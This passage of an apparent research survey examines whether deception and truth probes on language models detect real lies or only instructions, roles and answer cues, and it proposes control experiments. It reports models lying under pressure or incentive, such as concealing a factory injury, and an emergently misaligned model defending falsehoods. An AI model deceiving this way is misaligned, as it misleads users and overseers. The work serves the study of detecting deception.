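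The probe with the standard prompts scored only 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark that pressure a model to lie about facts it knows. In one example, the model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would make it sensitive to the answer the instructions prescribe. A probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697, but the researchers chose it after seeing how the candidate probes performed on these questions. The standard probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction as deceptive.

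Jayabahu worked out how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied". Let d(honest) and d(deceptive) be the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction. If the two instructions appear equally often, and every deceptive instruction calls for a lie, then

agreement = ½ [(1 − d(honest)) + d(deceptive)]

Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so labels based on the instruction matched labels based on whether the model lied 78.5% of the time. Gemma 2 9B obeyed one pair of instructions perfectly, so its two sets of labels were identical and no probe result could distinguish them. Only cases where a model disobeys can show whether the probe detects the instruction or the lie.

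In another of Jayabahu's experiments, the inserted replies stated no value, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on held-out wordings and trials. A high AUROC on this task is therefore no evidence that a probe can detect lies.

These probes may still help detect lies that nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds in Llama 3.1 70B. For instructed deception, the system prompt stated a fact and told the model to answer questions about it honestly, to invent something false, or to leave out relevant information. For spontaneous deception, it stated a fact and an incentive to hide it. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would bring heavy fines. These are the balanced accuracies at layer 35:

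| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.980 | 0.934 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better than probes trained on instructed deception, but much of the apparent difference arises because spontaneous deception is the harder test. When each probe was tested on the other kind of deception, the one trained on instructed deception reached 96% of the accuracy of a probe trained on the tested kind, and the one trained on spontaneous deception reached 98%.

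The two sets of answers were also labelled differently. The instruction determined the label for instructed answers, so the instructed probe could have learned to recognise the instruction. The spontaneous probe had no instruction to recognise. A language model labelled its answers, agreeing with a human rater on 85% of ratings for invention and 82% for omission. The spontaneous probe failed when restricted to the last token before the reply, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.530. The scenario alone evidently contained little useful information, so the probe's success probably depended on the reply.

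The instructed probe did much worse when it also had to identify the type of deception. It identified only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although it recognised over 99% of honest answers. The instructed and spontaneous deception directions had cosine similarities of 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission. Luikham takes this as evidence of a shared component, but ordinary cosine similarity predicts transfer only roughly. Across Ying and colleagues' datasets, it explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more explained 98%. Luikham's prompts, like Jayabahu's, stated the relevant facts, so the results concern how a model handles information it has just received rather than its stored beliefs.

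One part of the *Telling FIBS* (2026) dataset addresses this ambiguity by pairing instructions to lie and instructions to tell the truth with both honest and deceptive answers to trivia questions, so the instruction doesn't predict whether the answer is honest. Where an answer goes against the instruction, Gemma 3 27B wrote it under a different prompt. A probe trained on these conversations can't succeed by recognising the instruction alone, but it may learn to detect false answers rather than a model's decision to give them.

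## The beliefs of a character the model plays

Unlike an instruction to lie, a role doesn't specify which answers a model should give, so the model has to work them out. For example, a system prompt can begin "You are Charles Darwin" and set the scene in 1882 without mentioning the luminiferous aether, the substance that physicists of the time thought filled space and carried light waves. A model that plays Darwin well should still treat the aether as real, even though it will deny that the aether exists when it answers as the ordinary assistant.

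A truth probe applied to this model could follow what the assistant holds, what Darwin holds or what Darwin says. Four statements separate the first two:

| Statement | Ordinary assistant | Darwin in 1882 |
|---|---|---|
| The luminiferous aether transmits light | False | True |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | False | False |
| Species evolve by natural selection | True | True |
| The continents drift across the Earth | True | False |

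A probe that reads the assistant's beliefs should give its two highest scores to natural selection and continental drift. If it reads Darwin's beliefs, the two highest scores should go to natural selection and the aether. Darwin's statements may differ from both sets of beliefs, because a character can keep quiet, hedge or lie. For example, von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts about a character called Nora who privately believes a false sum and may or may not say so.

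### Decoding what somebody else believes

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) provides earlier evidence that a model can represent a character's beliefs separately from the facts. The study gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories, each followed by a possible belief. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The belief "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is false in both, but Noor still holds it when she misses the swap.

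Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on each attention head to predict whether a belief was true in a story and, separately, whether a character in the story held it. Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether the belief was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the character held it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

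The second result is the more interesting one. Let o be +1 if the belief is true in the story and −1 if it is false, and let s be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't. She holds the belief exactly when

o × s = 1

A linear probe can read this only if the model has already combined the two pieces of information, as with checking a stated result against the correct sum. The facts are easier to decode because the swap happens in both versions and a probe only has to detect which milk the story mentioned last.

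The model also seems to use these representations. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations towards "the character believes it, but it is false", accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%. A random push left it at 33%. But the stories supply all the relevant facts, and the model reads about Noor rather than speaking as her. The experiment therefore shows that a probe could track a character's belief, but not that a truth probe does so when the model plays a character.

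### Testing how deep a belief goes

What a model says while playing a role is poor evidence of what it believes, so researchers also need behavioural tests that check more than whether it repeats a claim. Slocum and colleagues developed such tests for the false claims they implanted. They define belief depth by three properties: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when it is scrutinised, and whether its activations resemble those for genuine knowledge.

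Tests of the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both prompted models and models trained on invented documents often relied on the false temperature. The two groups differed under scrutiny, as they had in debate with another model. When a system prompt warned the model that it had learned something false and told it to answer from common sense, the prompted models gave up their claims much more often than the trained models did.

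Reasoning from a claim is weak evidence of belief, since a model that is only pretending to believe the claim can do it too. Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that it believed the false claims, and it passed many of the same tests as the model trained on documents. They then used scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For several kinds of claim, the pretending model went along with the falsehood much less often than the document-trained model. Such scenarios seem a better test of belief than asking for another inference.

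Giving up a claim doesn't prove that the model never believed it. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, even the models trained on documents often abandoned their false claims, as a person with a sincere but mistaken belief might.

Training can also make these tests less informative. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model to treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge, without role-playing a model that believes it. They counted a response as a success only if it acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as the source. After training on 10,000 facts, the model succeeded on 86% of simple questions about new facts, compared with 9% for the original model. But it was still easier to talk out of a claim than models trained only on documents about that claim. In a further training stage, they rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, which they warn could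 teach it to hide the source without believing the fact more firmly.

### Putting Darwin's errors on a scale

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black studied role-play with probes and behavioural tests. The characters were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared 120 falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as the aether claim, with 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because both sets are false, a probe that reads only the assistant's beliefs should score them alike.

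Sturgeon and colleagues induced the characters in four ways:

- **Prompting:** a system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- **In-context examples:** up to 32 short questions and answers gave biographical facts in the first person without naming the character.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model trained on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- **Character training:** the model learned from a written account of the character's outlook, then from the character's reflections on itself.

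The fine-tuning probably taught the model each character's voice more than the character's beliefs. Every character answered the same 300 questions, including "Who are you?" and "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?"

For comparison, the researchers tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They used a Llama 3.3 70B model trained on bad medical advice and gave it false statements in 13 categories, including Holocaust denial, praise for dictators and ordinary factual errors.

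Fine-tuning can shift all of a probe's scores, so Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe after each change to the model's weights and put its scores on a common scale. If m(false) and m(true) are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements, a statement with score s has the calibrated score

z = (s − m(false)) / (m(true) − m(false))

The rescaled score, z, is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth. The lift is the change in z from before training to after. Suppose that before training, falsehoods average −4, truths average 6, and the aether claim scores −0.2, so z is 0.38. If the averages after training are −5 and 5 and the claim scores −0.7, z is 0.43. The lift is 0.05, even though the raw score fell.

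These are the main results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last two columns show how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged and how often it reasoned from the claim in a related question:

| Intervention | Lift | Defended | Reasoned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 (see below) | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

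After persona fine-tuning, the model gave answers that fitted the characters' identities 98% of the time. Yet the probe gave falsehoods that the characters would have accepted an average calibrated score of 0.43, against 0.86 for truths that they would also have accepted. So the probe mostly still tracked the assistant's beliefs, or something close to them.

The contrast between 0.05 and 0.28 is less clear-cut because the larger figure covers only the two categories that moved most: Holocaust denial and similar claims, and praise for perpetrators of atrocities. The average lift across all 13 categories is about 0.11. Some of these statements are also moral judgements, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, so a higher score need not mean that the model's belief about a fact has changed.

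The 0.12 for character training may not be a lift in the sense defined above, because the paper elsewhere gives the same figure as the difference between the shifts for accepted and rejected falsehoods. That difference also depends heavily on the probe. At layer 56, it was 0.20 with a retrained probe, 0.04 with the frozen original, and 0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction but recalculated the averages for true and false statements. All three figures are positive, which supports a real shift towards the character's views, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

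### Why the protection gap looks larger

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap", which measures how differently the two kinds of falsehood changed:

gap = change for accepted falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

At layer 56, the gap was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for prompting, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for 32 in-context examples. The gap of 0.93 is consistent with the lift of 0.05 because the two numbers measure different things. The gap seems to be in the probe's raw units, and it can be large without any falsehood moving towards the truth.

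The changes at layer 30 show how this happens:

| Statements | After prompting | After persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| True, accepted by the character | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False, rejected by the character | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False, accepted by the character | −0.91 | −0.07 |

Every average fell, so the gap of 0.97 with prompting (−0.91 − (−1.88)) arose entirely because claims like the one about the aether fell less than claims like the one about the Sun. On calibrated scales, the gap with fine-tuning was much smaller, 0.08 at layer 30 in one analysis and −0.03 at layer 56 in another.

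A constant shift would have lowered both sets equally, so it can't explain the gap. The probe may partly follow the character's beliefs, or any old-fashioned context may make old-fashioned claims look more plausible. To test this, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the character's biographical facts with others. On Llama, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88 with the right biography, 0.67 with facts drawn from the other characters' biographies and about 0.35 with encyclopedia facts. About three-quarters of the effect therefore remained without Darwin's own biography. On Qwen 3 8B, only the right biography produced a positive gap, which is better evidence that the particular character matters.

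A separate probe trained to distinguish falsehoods the character would accept from those it would reject was 95.2% accurate, so the model does carry information about the difference. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This result resembles Zhu and colleagues' finding that a character's belief and the facts can both be decodable. But many of the rejected falsehoods were invented for the experiment, while the accepted ones were real errors of the period. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise claims that people once made, whether or not this character would have believed them.

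### Would Darwin stand by the aether?

In the behavioural tests, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a claim as the character's own statement and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In one published example, the fine-tuned Darwin asserts that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, he replies, "I confess I am no physicist", and withdraws the claim while staying in character.

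That could be accurate role-play, since the system prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, and a naturalist might well defer to physicists. But modesty cannot explain the whole pattern, because the fine-tuned characters defended 65% of the true claims they would have accepted, 14% of the false claims they would have accepted, and 0.5% of the false claims they would have rejected.

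A character should accept both kinds of claim, so the drop from 65% to 14% suggests that the assistant's knowledge affects how firmly the character defends them. The drop from 14% to 0.5% suggests that the role matters too, although the period's real errors may also be easier to defend than invented ones. The probe gave some indication of which claims the characters would defend. They defended about 7% of statements one standard deviation below the average probe score and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

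Character training made the model much more committed to its characters' views. It defended 62% of the falsehoods its characters would have accepted and 13.5% of those they would have rejected. It also denied modern truths, such as continental drift, far more often than the original model did. These results are consistent with a real change in the model's beliefs, but the persona prompt was still present during the test, so the model could have given the same answers by playing the characters more convincingly.

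The emergently misaligned model shows more clearly that defending a claim isn't the same as believing it. It defended falsehoods 56% of the time across all 13 categories, and truths 35% of the time. It defended even ordinary errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany" at a high rate, yet the probe's lift for those errors was only 0.01. The model's training may have taught it to persist with bad answers, at least where the probe shows no sign that it has come to regard them as true.

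### Why long conversations moved the probe further

These shifts are mild compared with the inversions that Lampinen and colleagues found in conversations about chakras and consciousness. The two experiments differ in almost every part of the measurement:

| | Historical characters | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Last token of a statement | "Yes" or "No" |
| Speaker | The user | The model |
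| Items | Many claims from the character's era | Questions about the topic under discussion |
| Context | A description, short biographical answers or retraining | Several exchanges in which the model argues for a view |
| Probe training | Plain statements | Answers in ordinary and opposite-day chats |
| Measure | Average change in score | Difference between two answers to the same question |

Speaker and token position probably matter most. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in the user's turn and read the activation at the end of it, before the model had begun to reply as Darwin. The model did not yet have to give Darwin a view of the aether. Lampinen and colleagues read the activation at an answer that the model itself had apparently given, so their probe was more likely to register whether the answer suited the role.

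Sturgeon and colleagues report that scoring the claims in the assistant's turn doesn't significantly change their results. That counts against this explanation, but they give no figures for the comparison. In the same Llama model, von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC of only 0.63 on answers the model wrote as the assistant and in character. So a probe can work on claims in the user's turn and still do poorly on a character's own replies.

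Slocum and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 70B and read the probe in the assistant's turn. Their prompts usually inverted the probe, so the mild results for Darwin can't be because prompts are generally unable to do so in this model. But their prompts included arguments for the specific claim, while a description of Darwin leaves the model to infer his view of the aether.

The choice of items probably contributes for the same reason. In the chakras conversation, the model had already made claims about chakras for several turns, and only questions on that subject inverted. Half of the historical claims concerned the character's own field and half were general beliefs of the era, so many had little to do with the prompt. A fairer comparison would test claims about the aether after the model had defended it as Darwin for several turns.

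The length of the context seems to matter less than what it commits the model to. Opposite day inverted a probe within three exchanges, whereas a science-fiction story had little effect even though the researchers had asked for ten pages. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, the average protection gap at layer 30 was 0.88 with both 10 and 32 biographical facts.

The probes' training could also have contributed, but it is hard to say in which direction. Lampinen and colleagues' probe may have learned to detect whether a reply is appropriate, although the opposite-day examples should have reduced that problem. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe was not trained on replies, so it had less opportunity to learn what makes one appropriate.

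Finally, an average can hide inversions. A lift of 0.05 could mean that every claim's score rose by 0.05, or that one claim in twenty went from 0 to 1 while the rest stayed the same. Lampinen and colleagues' margin would reveal the second case if the questions concerned the claims whose scores changed. The equivalent for Darwin would be to compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" as his answers to whether the aether exists. If speaker and commitment explain most of the difference, "Yes" could score higher once he had argued for the aether, even if the probe scores the same claim as false when the user states it.

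## Controls that separate belief from stance

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the fullest test so far of whether probes track the ordinary assistant or the character it plays. Three models played 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, a phrenologist and an orthodox Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models wrote the falsehoods themselves, whereas Darwin's claims about the aether appeared in the user's turn. Each persona answered yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, and the same model also answered them as a helpful assistant. An automated judge and one of the researchers removed unclear cases, which left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, two per question from each model.

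The researchers labeled each answer according to the model's default belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently as the ordinary assistant when it has no incentive to say otherwise. They sampled the assistant's answer to each question five times and dropped the questions it got wrong. If the model says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther, the answer therefore counts as a lie, even though it suits the role.

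### True and false answers under one persona

If each answer stays with the prompt that produced it, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant's prompt, so a probe can succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the persona prompt, so that a conspiracy theorist appears to say once that the Moon landing was faked and once that it was real.

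This creates a new difficulty, because the true answer is now improbable and out of character. Three further tests therefore set truth against one rival at a time:

- **Likelihood:** a quiz awards points for wrong answers, and after many rounds the model expects the next answer to be wrong.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, the character who privately believes a false sum.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct sum comes in round ones, as "(13)", while the wrong sum comes as "[11]".

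The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training material. Nine rows cover the eight earlier probes because the researchers also adapted the plain-statement probe to chat format.

| Training material | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
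| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| A similar contrast, fitted by logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
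| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well when the true and false answers follow different prompts, but worse when both follow the conspiracy theorist's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe drops from 0.901 to 0.328. Unusual replies, such as a conspiracy theorist defending the Moon landing, don't seem to explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, where the false answers are just as unusual.

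In the compliance test, truth and compliance are exact opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.07 for truth has an AUROC of 0.93 for compliance. Improbability alone can't explain this, because the chat-format and "Did you lie?" probes failed the compliance test but were perfect on the likelihood test. The pattern was less uniform in the other two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, where a few earlier probes passed the compliance test.

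The likelihood test is easier to pass than it looks, though. Each quiz question comes with its "factual assessment", so the prompt contains the right answer just before the model gives the wrong one. A probe could pass by detecting whether the two answers match, without using what the model learned in training.

Among the earlier probes, the one trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt performed best under shared personas. It scored at least 0.90 on all three models and beat the new probe on Gemma 3, by 0.934 to 0.900. Its training set was by far the largest, with almost 130,000 replies, but unlike most of the others, it also paired each honest reply with a dishonest one that followed the same context.

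### The examples that made the difference

The new probe learns from plain and negated statements in chat format, plus von Klinski and colleagues' forced-opposite questions. In one, the system prompt says to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both possible replies and labels "Yes" as honest because it is correct. In these questions the obedient reply is always wrong, and the models gave it more than 99% of the probability shared between the two replies. The questions serve as the same kind of control for instructions as Jayabahu's mixed ally and rival trials did for the secret-value game.

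The researchers built the probe up in stages on Llama:

| Version | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same, but tested at the marker that ends the turn | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

For the personas, most of the gain on this model came from reading a different token. The forced-opposite questions added less there, but they alone fixed the compliance test. On Gemma 4 they seem to have mattered much more, because the chat-format probe scored 0.215 under shared personas and the full probe 0.988. (The full probe also trained on chemical symbols, but leaving those statements out made almost no difference on Llama.)

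One failure on Gemma 4 remains unexplained. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 when answers kept their own prompts and at least 0.990 on all three rival tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding factors remain to be found. One possible explanation is that the model answers the follow-up question in character. A flat-earther who has just called the Earth round has said something he believes is false, so "yes, I lied" would be the right reply for the role. The Nora test should have detected this, but Nora's prompt includes an explicit statement that her reply may disagree with her view, which makes the role much weaker. Asking "Did you lie?" after switching back to the assistant's prompt would test this explanation.

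Even a perfect score on these tests would not show whether the new probe tracks what the assistant believes or a judgement of factual correctness that the model forms when a question calls for it. Every response in the persona dataset answers a question, so the model is always under some pressure to reach a verdict, and the tests can't show what the probe would read without that pressure. The researchers also dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so the assistant's default beliefs always match the truth in the remaining data.

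### One statement, three prompts

To close the first gap, an experiment has to vary the request for a judgement while keeping the statement the same. Poulis and colleagues came close by using bare and questioned statements. In an appendix, they also compared the truth directions under their control prompts, and the results make the effect of the request harder to isolate. When "Is the following correct?" preceded the statement but no "Answer:" followed it, the direction stayed closely aligned with the one for bare statements. When a meaningless opening preceded the statement and "Answer:" followed it, the direction had low similarity to the bare one in most layers, though not as low as with a real question. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop changed little.

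Much of the apparent rotation therefore depends on probing the model at an answer cue. This fits the view that the question adds a verdict at the point where the model must answer, while mostly not changing how the model processes the statement. A fair comparison must therefore use the same ending for every prompt.

Here is a design that does so. Each statement appears after three openings of about the same length and before the same cue:

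- **No task:** "Green table running bright. The city of Paris is in France. Answer:"
- **Judge truth:** "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:"
- **Judge language:** "Is the following English? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:"

One prompt puts a meaningless opening before the statement, because a bare statement would be shorter than the other prompts. Researchers should match length in tokens, since *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that prompts with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. Half the statements are in English and half in Spanish, and half of those in each language are true, so the correct answer to the language question doesn't help predict whether a statement is true.

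The language question is the important addition because it requires a yes-or-no judgement that doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, like the sentence-comparison task that Wiswede and colleagues gave their control group. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) applied similar logic to model training. It trained sentence encoders on data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task, then tested whether a probe could still detect that property.

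The psychological experiments also suggest adding a question that requires understanding the statement but not judging its truth, such as whether it is about a place. People can often tell a sentence's language from a word or two, just as they can compare sentences without working out what they say. If the truth signal were weak under the language question, the model might not have processed the statement's meaning. The added question would separate this explanation from the possibility that the signal depends on being asked to judge truth.

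Researchers should read the activations both at the statement's full stop and at the final cue, "Answer:". This cue may suggest that a verdict is wanted, even after a meaningless opening, so it is a small demand characteristic that all three prompts share. At the full stop, the model has processed the question but not the cue.

### A worked example

Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A probe's average score under prompt c is then

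score = b + a(c) + ½ [g + h(c)] t

The baseline b is the average score of true and false statements under the no-task prompt, and the truth effect g is the gap between their scores under that prompt. The stance effect a(c) is how far prompt c moves all the scores, and the interaction h(c) is how much the prompt widens or narrows the gap. Both a and h are zero for the no-task prompt.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose researchers train a probe under the truth question and apply it unchanged to all three prompts. Each cell gives the average score for true statements, then for false ones:

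| What the probe reads | No task | Judge truth | Judge language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored belief only | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| A verdict formed on request | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Stored belief plus a verdict | 1, −1 | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Truth signal that any judgement strengthens | 1, −1 | 3, −3 | 3, −3 |
| Stored belief plus a lean towards "yes" | 2, −2 | 5, 1 | 2, −2 |

In the mixed case, the gap is 2 with no task and 6 under the truth question, so g is 2 and h is 4. The language question leaves the gap at 2. Subtracting one judgement task from the other isolates what is special about judging truth:

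h(truth) − h(language) = 4 − 0 = 4

If making any judgement strengthens the signal, the same subtraction gives zero. Comparing the truth question with no task would give the same result here as in the mixed case, but the language question distinguishes the two. When the model leans towards "yes", h is zero and a is 3.

AUROC would miss most of this. Suppose the scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the mixed case, AUROC is 0.998 with no task and 1.000 under the truth question, so it rises by only 0.002 when the gap triples. In the last row, AUROC is 1.000 under every prompt, but with a cut-off at zero, the probe would classify about 98% of false statements as true under the truth question. A researcher who reported only AUROC within each condition would conclude in both cases that the prompt made no difference.

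Raw gaps can also mislead, because a prompt that made every score three times as large would triple both the gap and the spread without adding any information about truth. Researchers should report the gap both in raw units and relative to the spread. They should also include statements harder than city facts, since a verdict has little room to improve a signal that is already strong.

Each statement appears under all three prompts, so researchers can calculate how its score changes between them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did something similar when they compared correct and random endings before and after shifting the activations. They estimated the interaction term in a two-by-two model, with standard errors clustered by statement.

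### Fixing the probe and varying the words

The example uses a frozen probe because differences between refitted probes may come from the fitting. But a single frozen probe is not enough here. A probe trained with no task may be insensitive to the axis on which a verdict appears, so it would show no interaction even if the model formed a verdict. Researchers should train a probe under each of the three prompts and test every probe on all three.

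The choice of wording also needs a control. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between model size and "evaluation awareness" score ranged from −0.988 to 0.939. The choice of pair could therefore determine whether a researcher concluded that larger models are more or less aware of being tested.

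More test items would not have solved this. For k wordings and n sets of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

where each V is the variance from that source. In Noël's data, reliability was 0.018 with one wording and one set of items. An unlimited supply of items would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited supply of wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a defensible comparison needs about nine or ten wordings. Truth probes may need fewer, because the wording doesn't enter their direction directly. Still, a result from one truth question and one language question could easily be about those two sentences.

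### What the final answer could contribute

Under the truth question, a probe that reads the upcoming "yes" would produce the same scores as one that reads a verdict. Random answer codes like those in Jayabahu's game remove part of this problem. For example, one trial could use K for "yes" and L for "no", and the next could use other letters. In one Mistral model that Jayabahu trained on the game, one probe read the secret value with an AUROC of 1.000 and another read the letter prescribed by the rules with an AUROC of 0.975, so the two can be decoded separately.

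With codes, K still means "yes", and "yes" still goes with true statements. Half the truth questions should therefore ask whether the statement is incorrect, so that "yes" goes with false statements in those questions. The correct answer for "The city of Paris is in France" is then "no". A probe that reads truth should still score that statement above "The city of Paris is in Egypt", while a probe that reads "yes" should score it below. Another version can separate truth from the prescribed answer by telling the model to give the wrong answer, as the forced-opposite questions do.

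The rest of the prompt, including the instructions, examples and role, must also be the same for true and false statements, or the probe may learn to tell the contexts apart. The split between training and test data matters too. On replies that stated no value, Jayabahu's probes distinguished honest from deceptive instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when test items came from the same games as training items. Their scores were much lower on held-out games and wordings.

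### Prompts with nothing to judge

Those valueless replies suggest another control. Researchers can replace the statement with a phrase that is neither true nor false, such as "The city of Paris and its bridges", and keep everything else the same. If the truth question still raises the probe's score by 3, the shift comes from the instruction, because the phrase makes no claim for the model to believe. Researchers can compare this shift with a(c) for real statements.

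The idea is close to Orne and Scheibe's study of sensory deprivation, which kept the panic button and the release form but left out the deprivation. Orne's other quasi-controls could also be adapted to probes. For a "non-experiment", researchers could show the model the instructions with a blank in place of the statement and ask which answer the prompt's writer seems to expect. If the model can't guess a preferred answer, but the probe's output still leans towards "yes" under that prompt, the lean would be hard to attribute to a hint. If the model does guess one, that shows only that the prompt contains a hint, and researchers would have to vary the hint to find out whether it changes the probe's output.

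Simulators correspond to models that pretend. Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to act as though it believed false claims, and von Klinski and colleagues did much the same with personas. If a probe scores pretended beliefs the same as genuine mistakes, its score can't be evidence that a belief is genuine.

In a task-set study, Wiswede and colleagues found a truth effect that carried over to trials requiring no judgement of truth. This suggests a way to test whether an evaluative stance persists in a model. The model would judge the truth of several statements and then receive a language question. If the gap between true and false statements is wider on that question than it is after several language questions, the stance has outlasted the request that created it. The earlier statements would have to be the same in both conversations, because a run of false statements can itself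 change how a model treats what follows.

### How much the text gives away

A probe may also score well because the wording of the statements reveals which are true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring this with a text-only baseline. A classifier that sees only short sequences of letters and words, and no activations, trains and tests on the same split as the probe. Its accuracy is the floor. If the ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input, the share of the available room that the probe recovers is

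U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to Marks and Tegmark's datasets. On the number comparisons, the text-only classifier was 97–99% accurate, so a probe trained and tested on them shows very little. On the city statements, the classifier did no better than chance.

The probes transferred well from the number comparisons to Spanish–English translations, with 97% accuracy against 49% for a text-only classifier trained on the same comparisons. With a ceiling of 1, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. But wording alone may explain one familiar failure of transfer, from city statements to negated ones. A text-only classifier trained on the city statements was 35% accurate on the negated ones, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries and the "not" reversed their labels. The published probe for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model was 37% accurate on the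 same test.

The three-prompt design uses the same statements under every prompt, so any cues to truth in their text are also the same. Such a cue could produce the truth effect g by itself, but it could produce an interaction only if the model used it more under one prompt than another. Statements with a floor near chance avoid both problems.

Researchers shouldn't train a probe to tell the truth question from the language question and call it a stance detector, because the same baseline shows that the words of the prompt already separate the two perfectly. Similarly, Noël found that, on a dataset used to measure evaluation awareness, a count of the words in each prompt distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

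### Checking what the model does

These results can't be interpreted without the model's answers, because a model might ignore the language question and judge truth anyway. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) gave people and models misleading instructions, such as a question about whether two sentences share many words. It used items for which the intended task and the misleading one had opposite answers, so each response showed which task the respondent was doing. "The city of Paris is in Egypt" works the same way here, because the answer is "yes" if the question is about English and "no" if it is about truth.

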